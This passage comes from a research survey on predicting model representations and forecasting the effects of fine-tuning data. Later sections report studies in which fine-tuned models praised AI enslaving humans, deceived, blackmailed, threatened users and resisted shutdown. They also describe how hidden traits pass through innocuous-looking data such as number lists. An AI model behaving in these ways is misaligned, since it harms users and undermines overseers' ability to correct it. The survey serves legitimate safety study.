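Co-occurrence theories give each word one vector, but a transformer changes that vector at every layer, depending on the context. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, asked how much of the change in a token's average vector follows from average attention alone. For each attention head, they measured P_st, the average share of attention that token s gives to token t across a corpus. The head's average contribution to s is then approximately

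ẑ_s = Σ P_st v(c_t), summed over all tokens t.

Here c_t is the average vector for token t at that layer, and v converts a vector into the value the head passes on. This mean-field approximation ignores any link between how much attention a token gets in a particular context and what it contributes there.

The researchers started from the token embeddings and added these contributions layer by layer, applying each feedforward network just once to the average vector. They compared the predicted average vectors for the 1,000 most frequent tokens with the real ones, and tried several substitutes for the measured attention. The table shows the cosine similarities, averaged over layers:

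| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Co-occurrence within five words | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| None: each token processed alone | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

A numerical problem in Qwen's first layer distorts its co-occurrence result. In GPT-2 and Gemma, co-occurrence seems to do nearly as well as measured attention, but much of its score comes from the model's weights, not the counts. Co-occurrence adds only about 0.04 to the score from processing each token alone, while measured attention adds 0.11 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Gemma. Even the best of these predictions requires a trained model, because it uses that model's average attention and weights.

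Average vectors also omit what a model computes from a particular context. To measure this, Adler and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head with an estimate based on which tokens the context contained, regardless of their order. On ordinary web text, this raised GPT-2's loss by 2.36 on a natural-log scale, which typically cuts the probability of the correct next token to about a tenth of its previous value. The loss rose by more than 9 when the prompt contained a repeated sequence to continue, or five worked examples of a task such as giving antonyms.

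Early in training, the same replacement had almost no effect. In saved copies of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, replacing attention for the 1,000 most frequent tokens left the loss nearly unchanged for about the first hundred steps, even though the models had already improved a great deal. The attention patterns had hardly changed from their random starting point, so this early learning took place in other parts of the network. The effect on the loss started to grow after step 128 and rose sharply around the time when models develop induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the context. This happened after the same amount of training text in all three models.

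At the end of training, the three models had similar losses with the replacement in place, but the larger models predicted better without it. The larger models' advantage therefore comes from context-specific computation, which these averages miss. Theories based on corpus averages may work best for models early in training and explain a smaller share of what matters in large, fully trained ones.

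### Features that get more room

In the small network that Lampinen and colleagues trained, a simple feature took up far more of the variance than an equally useful complex one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), an earlier study from the same group, varied other properties of the features. Features took up more of the representation when the network learned them earlier or when they were more common in the training examples. The position at which the network had to output a feature also affected how much of the representation it took up. None of these changes much affected the feature's role in producing the answers.

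A feature's frequency can be measured from the data, but the order in which a network learns features also depends on how the developer arranges the training. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the difficult feature first, the gap between the features narrowed but did not disappear. They suggest that part of the remaining gap may come from the number of ways to encode a feature. A linear feature has essentially one natural encoding, up to a linear transformation, while a nonlinear feature may have several that are not equivalent.

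Two developers could therefore train on the same examples in different orders and get models that behave alike but have different principal components. A calculation from word counts can't distinguish between these models, because the counts are the same in any order.

### Same predictions, different representations

By a result from identifiability theory, if two models make the same predictions and have the same number of dimensions, their final-layer vectors can differ only by a linear transformation, provided the vectors span the whole space. In the first model, the log-odds of token y against a reference token y₀ are λ(x) · ( γ(y) − γ(y₀) ), where λ(x) is the context vector and γ(y) the unembedding vector. If a second model gives the same probabilities, its vectors λ′ and γ′ must produce the same log-odds, so each token y gives one linear equation connecting λ(x) and λ′(x). With as many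 independent equations as dimensions, the only solution is λ(x) = A λ′(x), where the matrix A is the same for every context.

Real models never predict identically, and their vectors can differ greatly even when their predictions differ only slightly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* with a construction that works even for a four-word vocabulary. In one model, the unembedding vectors for "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" each have a length of 10 and are spaced 90 degrees apart around a circle, in that order. In a second model, "dog" and "car" are swapped. In both models, each context has a vector of length one that points toward its correct next word.

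Both models then give the correct word a probability of about 0.9999. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which measures the extra loss from using one model's probabilities instead of the other's, is only about 0.0005. But the context vectors for "cat" point in the opposite direction from those for "car" in one model, and from those for "dog" in the other. A linear transformation keeps opposite vectors opposite, so it can't turn the first arrangement into the second. Lengthening the unembedding vectors brings the predictions closer together without changing the context vectors.

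The difference is in the probabilities of unlikely words, which hardly affect the loss. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the average squared difference between two models' logits is small enough, their final-layer vectors must be close to linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee:

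squared logit distance ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

In this formula, τ is a lower limit on the probability that either model assigns to any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. We can therefore infer little about the vectors, even from an extremely small KL divergence.

The 2026 study also tested this by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" that classified pictures of birds and had also learned attributes such as crest colour. Some students matched the teacher's probabilities by minimising KL divergence, and others matched its logits.

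| Network | Correct bird class | Attribute read by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Students matching probabilities | 93% | 6% |
| Students matching logits | 92% | 72% to 75% |

Guessing would get about 3% of the attributes right. The students that matched probabilities learned to classify the birds, but a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the attributes from them. The comparison is not quite fair, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher's probabilities. These were also image classifiers with 33 classes, so the result may not apply to language models, whose many plausible next tokens constrain the vectors more. In the 2025 study's tests on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that size may reduce the problem.

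### Orderly and disorderly networks

These theorems cover only the last layer before the output, where the link between vectors and predictions is simplest. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, looked for differences in earlier layers. They used small networks that each draw one picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Every neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, which makes the entire computation visible.

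Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where users chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. One network drew a skull. The researchers trained a second network, with the same layers and connections but random initial weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two pictures looked the same, but the networks produced them differently. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate neurons represented the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network had a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two halves of the image did not become symmetric until the output layer.

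In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's representation unified and factored, because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. The disorder remained when they used principal components and random directions in weight space, which suggests that it was not an effect of looking at individual neurons instead of directions.

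The experiment shows that networks with the same inputs and outputs can have very different hidden representations. It is weaker evidence that language models are fractured, because each network had only one picture to reproduce and nothing in its training rewarded an encoding that would work for other pictures. The direct evidence from language models includes a counting test in which GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. This suggests that GPT-3 didn't use one general method for counting, but it is a small test of an old model.

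The network's design also matters. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds orderly solutions to Picbreeder images only within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection. Changing the training objective can also make the representation more regular. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the main network's activity, and rewarded the main network for activity that was easy to compress. With this addition, a network drew almost the same butterfly as before, but its internal activity was more regular.

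Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. In a typical run without it, the transformer fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it had not seen. With the compression reward, the median run needed about one-twelfth as many steps. Neither training change altered the examples, so data analysis alone could not have predicted the effect.

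Shai and colleagues take their factoring experiments as grounds for optimism about representations, because their transformers separated five hidden processes without any special reward. Their result may differ from that of the picture networks because the tasks were different. The five processes could produce far too many sequences to memorise, so tracking each process separately was useful throughout training, whereas the picture networks had a single fixed target. The two groups also measured different things. A network might keep its activity for separate processes in separate subspaces but still compute it with tangled weights, and Shai and colleagues did not test how changing the weights would affect the output.

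Such tangles could affect later training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) compared networks that computed the absolute value, |x|. They built some by hand so that the positive and negative sides shared the same weights, and trained others from random weights. They then repeatedly fine-tuned the networks on positive numbers only, switching between the original slope and a new one. The hand-built networks preserved the function for negative numbers much better, but a large enough change in slope could break even their symmetry.

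Lehman and Stanley also point out that more than one orderly solution can fit a fixed set of examples. Between −1 and 1, the function |x| is identical to one cycle of a repeating triangle wave. A network trained on any amount of data from this range could represent either function, and the difference would appear only outside the range or when someone tried to modify the network.

### Predicting orbits without mechanics

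In 2025, Vafa and colleagues used this kind of ambiguity to test whether accurate models learn the rules behind their data. Their method, called an inductive-bias probe, takes a trained model, trains it further on a small amount of data from a new task, and examines how it generalises. If the model has learned the supposed rules, its predictions for new cases should follow them.

The test has been applied to transformers trained on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the orbits well but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks. They behaved as though they had learned shortcuts that suited the original task.

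The result counts against the idea that a good predictor will always discover the simplest explanation of its data. It is compatible with the theory of optimal prediction, which requires a model to keep only the information that affects future observations. Kepler could describe a planet's future positions with an ellipse and a rule for its speed, decades before Newton explained the orbit by a force. A model that does the same doesn't need to represent the force, even though someone could calculate it from what the model does represent. A failure on the new task also doesn't prove that the relevant information is missing, because the model may encode it in a form that a small amount of further training can't easily use.

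### Do different models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that representations become more alike as models grow and improve, even when some models learn from text and others from images. Under their platonic representation hypothesis, this happens because all the data comes from the same world. If the hypothesis is right, the details of architecture and training should matter less in larger, better models.

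The evidence for convergence between models depends on how one measures similarity. Huh and colleagues found only limited convergence with standard linear measures, and more when they compared which inputs were nearest neighbours in each model. Nielsen and colleagues note that this fits their theory, because training brings models' predictions close in KL divergence, which does not guarantee that the models' vectors match linearly.

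Picozzi avoids the problem of comparing vectors by comparing predictions. For two next-token distributions p and q, the Fisher–Rao distance is

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ √(p_i q_i) ).

The distance between two predicted distributions is zero if they are identical and largest if they share no possible tokens. For each model, a table lists the distances between its predictions for a set of contexts. The comparison tests whether the pairs of contexts, ranked by distance, are in the same order for two models. The models can have different vocabularies, because each distance involves only one model.

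The average rank correlation between these tables was 0.88 across ten models, which had 70 million to 7 billion parameters and included transformers and two other architectures. When Picozzi used distances between the models' internal vectors, the correlation was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer.

In a controlled experiment, Picozzi trained three kinds of network on each language in eight pairs of artificial languages with the same token frequencies and overall unpredictability. When the networks were compared at equal accuracy, switching languages changed the distances between predictions almost exactly as expected from the languages' statistics. The choice of architecture had very little effect on these distances.

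These results are strong evidence that the data determines what a model predicts, but any two models that accurately match the statistics of a language almost have to give similar probabilities. The correlations for internal vectors are more relevant to predicting representations, and they are compatible with the differences that Kumar and Lampinen and their colleagues found. These correlations may also understate the similarity, because a linear transformation can change the distances between vectors without changing any prediction. Forecasts based on data are therefore more reliable for which contexts a model distinguishes than for the distances and principal components in its hidden layers.

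Some structure carries over between models. When Picozzi transferred a linear probe for eight categories of meaning from one model to another, its accuracy was 0.66, compared with 0.72 within the same model and 0.125 for guessing. The average distances between representations in two language models also had a rank correlation of 0.39 with those in a vision model trained without any text. After controlling for how often words co-occur, 84% of this association remained, so co-occurrence explains little of it. This supports Huh and colleagues' idea that the world gives different models some common structure, although a correlation of 0.39 is much lower than a single shared representation would produce.

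## Can the effects of fine-tuning data be predicted before training?

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so a developer who wants to know what a few thousand new examples will do can study the model's representations as well as the data, which is impossible before pretraining. The examples are also few enough to read, though two findings from 2025 showed that even a careful reader can miss their effects.

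### Bad code and broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When asked about other subjects, the models sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or behaved deceptively (The Decoder, *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. GPT-4o gave troubling answers to non-coding questions about 20% of the time (Kowatek, *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*).

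*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The flaws alone therefore can't be the cause. *Emergent Misalignment and Emergent Alignment* suggests that the implied intent makes the difference, because an assistant that adds flaws nobody asked for seems malicious.

One explanation is that the model already represents malicious characters from pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthens that representation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that push a model towards misaligned answers. The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, so they named it the "toxic persona".

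*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced similar features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. The topic of a dataset is therefore not enough to predict whether fine-tuning on it will cause emergent misalignment.

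The format of the data matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewrote several datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. For example, bad medical advice about donating blood became a program that applies the same wrong rule. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

A forecast also has to specify the test conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations in different proportions. The model appeared aligned on the standard questions at every proportion. But when its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) was about coding, misalignment increased with the share of insecure code in the training data.

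### Traits hidden in numbers

The second finding, by Cloud and colleagues, involves data with no visible flaw. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt saying it loves cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer containing anything but numbers and separators. The "student", a copy of the original model without the cat prompt, is then fine-tuned on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "cat".

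Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They also found that it happened when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment. The transfer worked mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this condition. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ, that improves its performance on some task. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the student's training inputs with respect to its weights. The step changes the teacher's outputs on those inputs by about JΔ. Because the student still has the original weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's by the same amount.

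If the student minimises the squared gap, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. The dot product of this step with the teacher's step is proportional to

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's outputs on these inputs changed at all, the student moves partly in the same direction, and a small enough step improves the student's performance on the teacher's task. This holds even when the inputs are unrelated to that task.

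For example, suppose a model has two weights, the teacher's step is (0.3, 0.4), and the derivatives of the output for some list of numbers are 1 and −2. The teacher's output changes by 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the student's step is proportional to −0.5 × (1, −2) = (−0.5, 1). Its dot product with the teacher's step is −0.15 + 0.4 = 0.25, which is positive.

Suppose another student has different starting weights, with derivatives of 2 and 1, and must also lower its output by 0.5. Its step is proportional to (−1, −0.5), and the dot product is −0.5. This student learns to match the same number, but its step has a component opposite to the teacher's. The same dataset can therefore give one model a trait and not another, so the data alone isn't enough to predict the result for both.

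The theorem covers only one training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls ghost outputs. The teacher learned to classify digits without any training on the ghost outputs. The student then learned to copy only the teacher's ghost outputs, on images of random noise.

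The student never saw a digit during training, but it classified real ones with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing. Its updates pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, the student copied the ghost outputs as well as before, but its accuracy fell to 10%. In this network, the theorem's mechanism persists over many steps. Accuracy still varied from 26% to 76% across 100 runs, so the theory predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size.

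### The training method matters too

Language models show less robust transfer. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

The rank r limits how complex the correction BA can be, and α sets its scale. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

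The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the student mentioned them in 97.9% of its answers with the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tested the student without the training prompt would conclude that training had no effect, or even that it made the student like wolves less.

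Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. That can't be the whole explanation, because subliminal learning also occurred in the digit network, an ordinary small network trained without LoRA. The training method may also affect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another study in which LoRA training on insecure code activated a misaligned persona in a 32-billion-parameter model, while training all the weights on the same data did not.

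*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) finds that the cat prompt shifts the teacher's residual stream by a roughly constant vector, and that fine-tuning on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. The trait rarely transfers between different models because a direction that represents "cats" in one doesn't represent "cats" in another.

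Blank and colleagues' account also gives a forecast of which preferences will transfer. For 16 animals, they added the teacher's vector to the original model and measured how often it then named the animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, these rates correlated at 0.75 with the students' preferences after training. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and those preferences did not transfer. Peacocks were an exception, because their vector had a strong effect but the preference did not transfer until the researchers extended training from two passes through the data to ten. However, this forecast requires knowing the teacher's system prompt, because someone who received only the numbers would not know which vector to test.

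Knowing how a model behaves before fine-tuning may not be enough to predict the effects of fine-tuning. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) first trained some models to link two behaviours, such as a preference for owls and a second, unrelated habit. After this round, both behaviours were at or near zero, so a behavioural test would have found almost no difference between these models and those that had not received it. Training for one behaviour then produced the other as well, but only in the models that had received the earlier round.

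### Measuring a trait in the training data

Developers can also look for a trait's direction in the representations of the training examples. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this approach in 2025 with persona vectors, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Given a trait described in words, such as "evil", the model answers questions under system prompts that encourage the trait and under others that discourage it. The persona vector v is the difference between the model's average representations under the two kinds of prompt.

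To examine a dataset, one compares each training answer yᵢ to a prompt xᵢ with the answer y′ᵢ that the original model would give. If a(x, y) is the model's average representation of an answer, the projection difference is

ΔP = (1/n) Σ [ a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, y′ᵢ) ] · v / |v|.

Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer is necessary because some prompts produce a high projection whatever the answer. For instance, a question about a film villain may give even a harmless reply a high projection onto the "evil" direction. A training answer with a projection of 3.1 should push the model very little if the model's own answer has a projection of 2.9, but much more if it has a projection of 0.4.

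According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then expressed the trait. This movement can be measured only after training, so it can't be used to predict the trait in advance. To flag suspicious datasets before training, Chen and colleagues proposed a different measure, the projection difference. It can also flag individual examples that ordinary content filters miss. Some harmful data contains little that such filters would detect. For example, fine-tuning on maths problems with wrong solutions made models more evil.

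The method covers only traits that someone has thought to describe, and a large projection difference does not by itself show how often the trait will appear. *Concept Influence* (2026) tries to identify the training examples responsible for a trait more accurately by combining trait vectors with gradients, which estimate how training on each example would change the model.

Li and colleagues question whether a single direction can represent misalignment. In one version of the open model Olmo, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A direction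 that works for one dataset may therefore be misleading for another. However, Li and colleagues extracted these directions from models that were already misaligned, while a persona vector comes from the original model, so their experiment does not directly test the projection difference.

### Which prompts will turn harmful?

Li and colleagues also tried to forecast where misalignment will appear. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and calculated the centre of its representations. They measured the distance from this centre to each of 822 prompts from real conversations. After fine-tuning, they used another language model to score how evil the answers were.

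The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. This supports the view that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest for inputs that resemble the training examples.

This result looks stronger than a forecast for a single prompt would be, partly because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the noise. For each combination, they also reported the layer with the highest correlation, which they could identify only after training, although many other layers showed the pattern too. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for an evil answer, also tended to be closer to the training data for three of the four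 datasets. The distance did not predict the effect of adding a few random tokens to a prompt, even though those tokens could change the answers considerably.

The distance ranks prompts for a model that will become misaligned, but it does not predict whether a dataset will cause misalignment.

Li and colleagues treat the pattern as evidence against the persona explanation. When they told the original models to act evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, so a general evil persona doesn't produce the pattern. But fine-tuning might teach a model to adopt the persona mainly in contexts like the training data, and then the pattern would fit both accounts.

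### Simulating fine-tuning with an average vector

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a method that forecasts an actual rate of behaviour. They call the task Data2Behavior. The original model reads each training example, and the method records its representation of the last token at every layer. The average of these vectors, h, summarises the dataset. While the model answers test questions, the method adds this summary to its activations a:

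a′ = a + αh.

The researchers choose the strength α. No weights change, and the model's answers are supposed to show how it would behave after fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues tested this on datasets that made models favour a particular animal, place or politician without mentioning it. Keyword searches and a check by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

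| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The forecast increase for Reagan is only 14% of the actual increase, and the forecast for New York is in the wrong direction.

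The close forecasts are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried strengths (α) from 0 to 8 and reported the best result instead of fixing the strength in advance. The choice had a large effect in a test with small samples of the Reagan data. A strength of 2 gave rates of about 18% to 21%, while a strength of 3 gave 0% to 12% because the model started to produce nonsense.

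If "best" means closest to the true outcome, the forecast requires knowing that outcome in advance. The published figures suggest that it means the highest rate. On two datasets of ordinary instructions, the researchers reported forecasts of 47.3% and 52.1% unsafe answers, using a strength of 2. The true rates after fine-tuning were 41.9% and 44.9%, and a strength of 1 would have come closer to both. But a method that always takes the highest rate could not have forecast the fall for New York, because the range includes a strength of zero, which leaves the model at its starting rate.

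That fall had little to do with the hidden preference, since fine-tuning on comparable data without the preference reduced the rate even further, to 0.8%. The method may have detected a slight pull towards New York in the data, but it missed the much larger effect of fine-tuning itself.

The researchers also counted changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varied between models and tasks. The method's clean record on data without hidden preferences therefore depends partly on where they set it.

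The safety results have a similar problem. The rate of unsafe answers rose every time, as forecast. But the forecasts were higher for the two instruction datasets than for the two datasets of secure and insecure code, while the actual rates were higher for the code datasets. Secure code also produced slightly more unsafe answers than insecure code (47.9% compared with 45.4%), so this experiment did not reproduce the contrast Betley and colleagues found between the two.

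These results show that the average vector often contains some information about a dataset's side effects. To show that it predicts them, the researchers would have to choose the strength and the threshold on some datasets, then test the method on others without adjusting them. As a rough screen, the method is faster than fine-tuning, taking about 450 seconds for the panda data on one graphics card compared with about 2,500.

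### Forecasts for unseen models and datasets

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster must estimate the probability that a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure in a given model. They developed their forecaster on weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets held out from development.

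Their forecaster uses a simple statistical model to turn four pieces of information into a probability. Two come from a language model, which reads a sample of the dataset and rates how coherently the data pushes towards the failure in question and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. The other two are how often that failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already shows it.

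A common score for such forecasts is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased got a higher forecast than one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The combined forecaster scored 0.80. Leading language models that only read examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast the effects on themselves scored 0.45.

The probabilities were also fairly accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.134. Failures increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would have given an error of about 0.17.

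This is the clearest evidence here that a forecast can work on new models and new data. But the statistical model relied almost entirely on how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour, so it mostly identified bad datasets rather than particular failures. Most of the datasets also contained flawed answers that the researchers had added. A safety monitor had missed the examples in the purpose-made sets, but they still contained flaws that a careful reader could find.

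When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real collection of conversations, models did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed no clear benefit in longer simulated conversations.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report similar difficulties at Google DeepMind. They studied a version of Gemini that confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of training prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. The behaviours seem to have come largely from the model that wrote the original answers, and someone reading those answers may not be able to detect this influence.

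### Data chosen to surprise

A forecaster might succeed on visibly flawed data but fail on the cases that matter most, where the data looks ordinary. Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset for business skills had made the model more dishonest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such data. The program looked for sets of about 150 questions and answers that seemed ordinary, produced one of eight behaviours in a small Qwen model, and had effects that other language models found hard to recognise. The behaviours included threatening the user and resisting shutdown. The search produced 6,575 datasets, while earlier studies had found only dozens of examples.

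In a test on 64 of these datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to pick, from eight options, a behaviour that each dataset would produce. They were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours. Always answering that the model would become more likely to resist shutdown would have scored 67%, slightly better than the researchers. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to produce, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

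The language model therefore has some ability to forecast surprising effects. This does not contradict the poor results that Chen and colleagues got from similar models, because the tasks differ. Here the model was told that each dataset produced at least one of eight behaviours. In *Alignment Forecasting*, the models had to judge whether a particular failure would increase at all, and usually the failure did not increase.

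Ye and colleagues also tested how much the effects depend on the starting model by fine-tuning five other models, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Of the datasets, 72% increased the target behaviour in all five models. Among datasets whose effect none of the language models had guessed, 53% did. Most of these side effects therefore come from the data and are not specific to one model, unlike preferences hidden in numbers. However, some datasets did not produce their effect again when the researchers repeated the training, which limits how accurate any forecast could be.

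### Direction, size and blind tests

The methods differ in what they forecast and in how much the researchers knew about the outcome when they made their choices:

| Method | What it forecasts | Was the forecast blind? |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on a persona vector | Direction of change in a named trait, and which datasets push harder | The calculation needs no outcomes, but converting it into a rate would |
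| Steering with the teacher's vector (Blank and colleagues) | Which traits will transfer | Largely, but it requires the teacher's system prompt |
| Distance to the training data (Li and colleagues) | Which prompts will get worse answers | Partly, since the researchers chose the layer afterwards |
| Average vector of the data (Wang and colleagues) | The rate of a behaviour | No, since they chose the strength from a range of results |
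| Combined forecaster (Chen and colleagues) | The probability that a failure will increase | Yes, on unseen models and datasets |
| Reading the examples (Ye and colleagues) | Which of eight behaviours will appear | Yes |

The blind forecasts predict whether a behaviour will appear or increase, but not by how much. Only Wang and colleagues forecast a rate, and their forecast was not blind. For small datasets, a developer can measure the size of an effect by fine-tuning a copy of the model and testing it, which took less than an hour for the panda data. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses dataset statistics and short trial runs to forecast a fine-tuned model's performance, but it does not assess safety. A trial run reveals only the behaviours that someone tests for, under the prompts they use.

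## Could dangerous capabilities or goals be foreseen before a model is trained?

Before pretraining, a developer has only the corpus to examine, and trial runs are expensive, whereas before fine-tuning there is already a model to examine and the developer can usually afford a trial run. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and models of that size are small by current standards. Even a rough forecast from the text alone would be useful, though its accuracy would depend on what the developer wants to foresee.

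### Knowledge, capability, disposition and goal

The corpus bears differently on what a model knows, what it can do, what it tends to do and what it tries to bring about. The relation between companies and their chief executives is a harmless example:

| Property | Example | What the training text could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: facts the model can recall | It can name a company's chief executive | How often the two names appear together |
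| Capability: tasks the model can complete | It can write a shareholder letter in the executive's style | Whether the text contains the facts and similar letters, but not how well the model will combine them |
| Disposition: what the model tends to do when it has a choice | It labels the letter as an imitation, or passes it off as genuine | How people and AI systems behave in similar situations in the text |
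| Goal: an outcome the model pursues across situations | It tries to make readers believe the letter, and changes its method if that fails | Which aims the characters in the text have, but not which ones the model will adopt |

Forecasting gets harder from the top of the table to the bottom. A model often learns a fact from a limited number of documents, which an auditor can count or a developer can remove. A capability may combine skills learned from unrelated parts of the corpus. Dispositions and goals also depend on training after pretraining, and much of that training uses text that doesn't exist when the forecast is made.

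### Auditing a harmless relation

An auditor with access to the corpus could take a list of companies and their chief executives and count the training sequences that contain both names in each pair. The auditor could then use Merullo and colleagues' frequency thresholds to forecast whether a model will encode the relation linearly.

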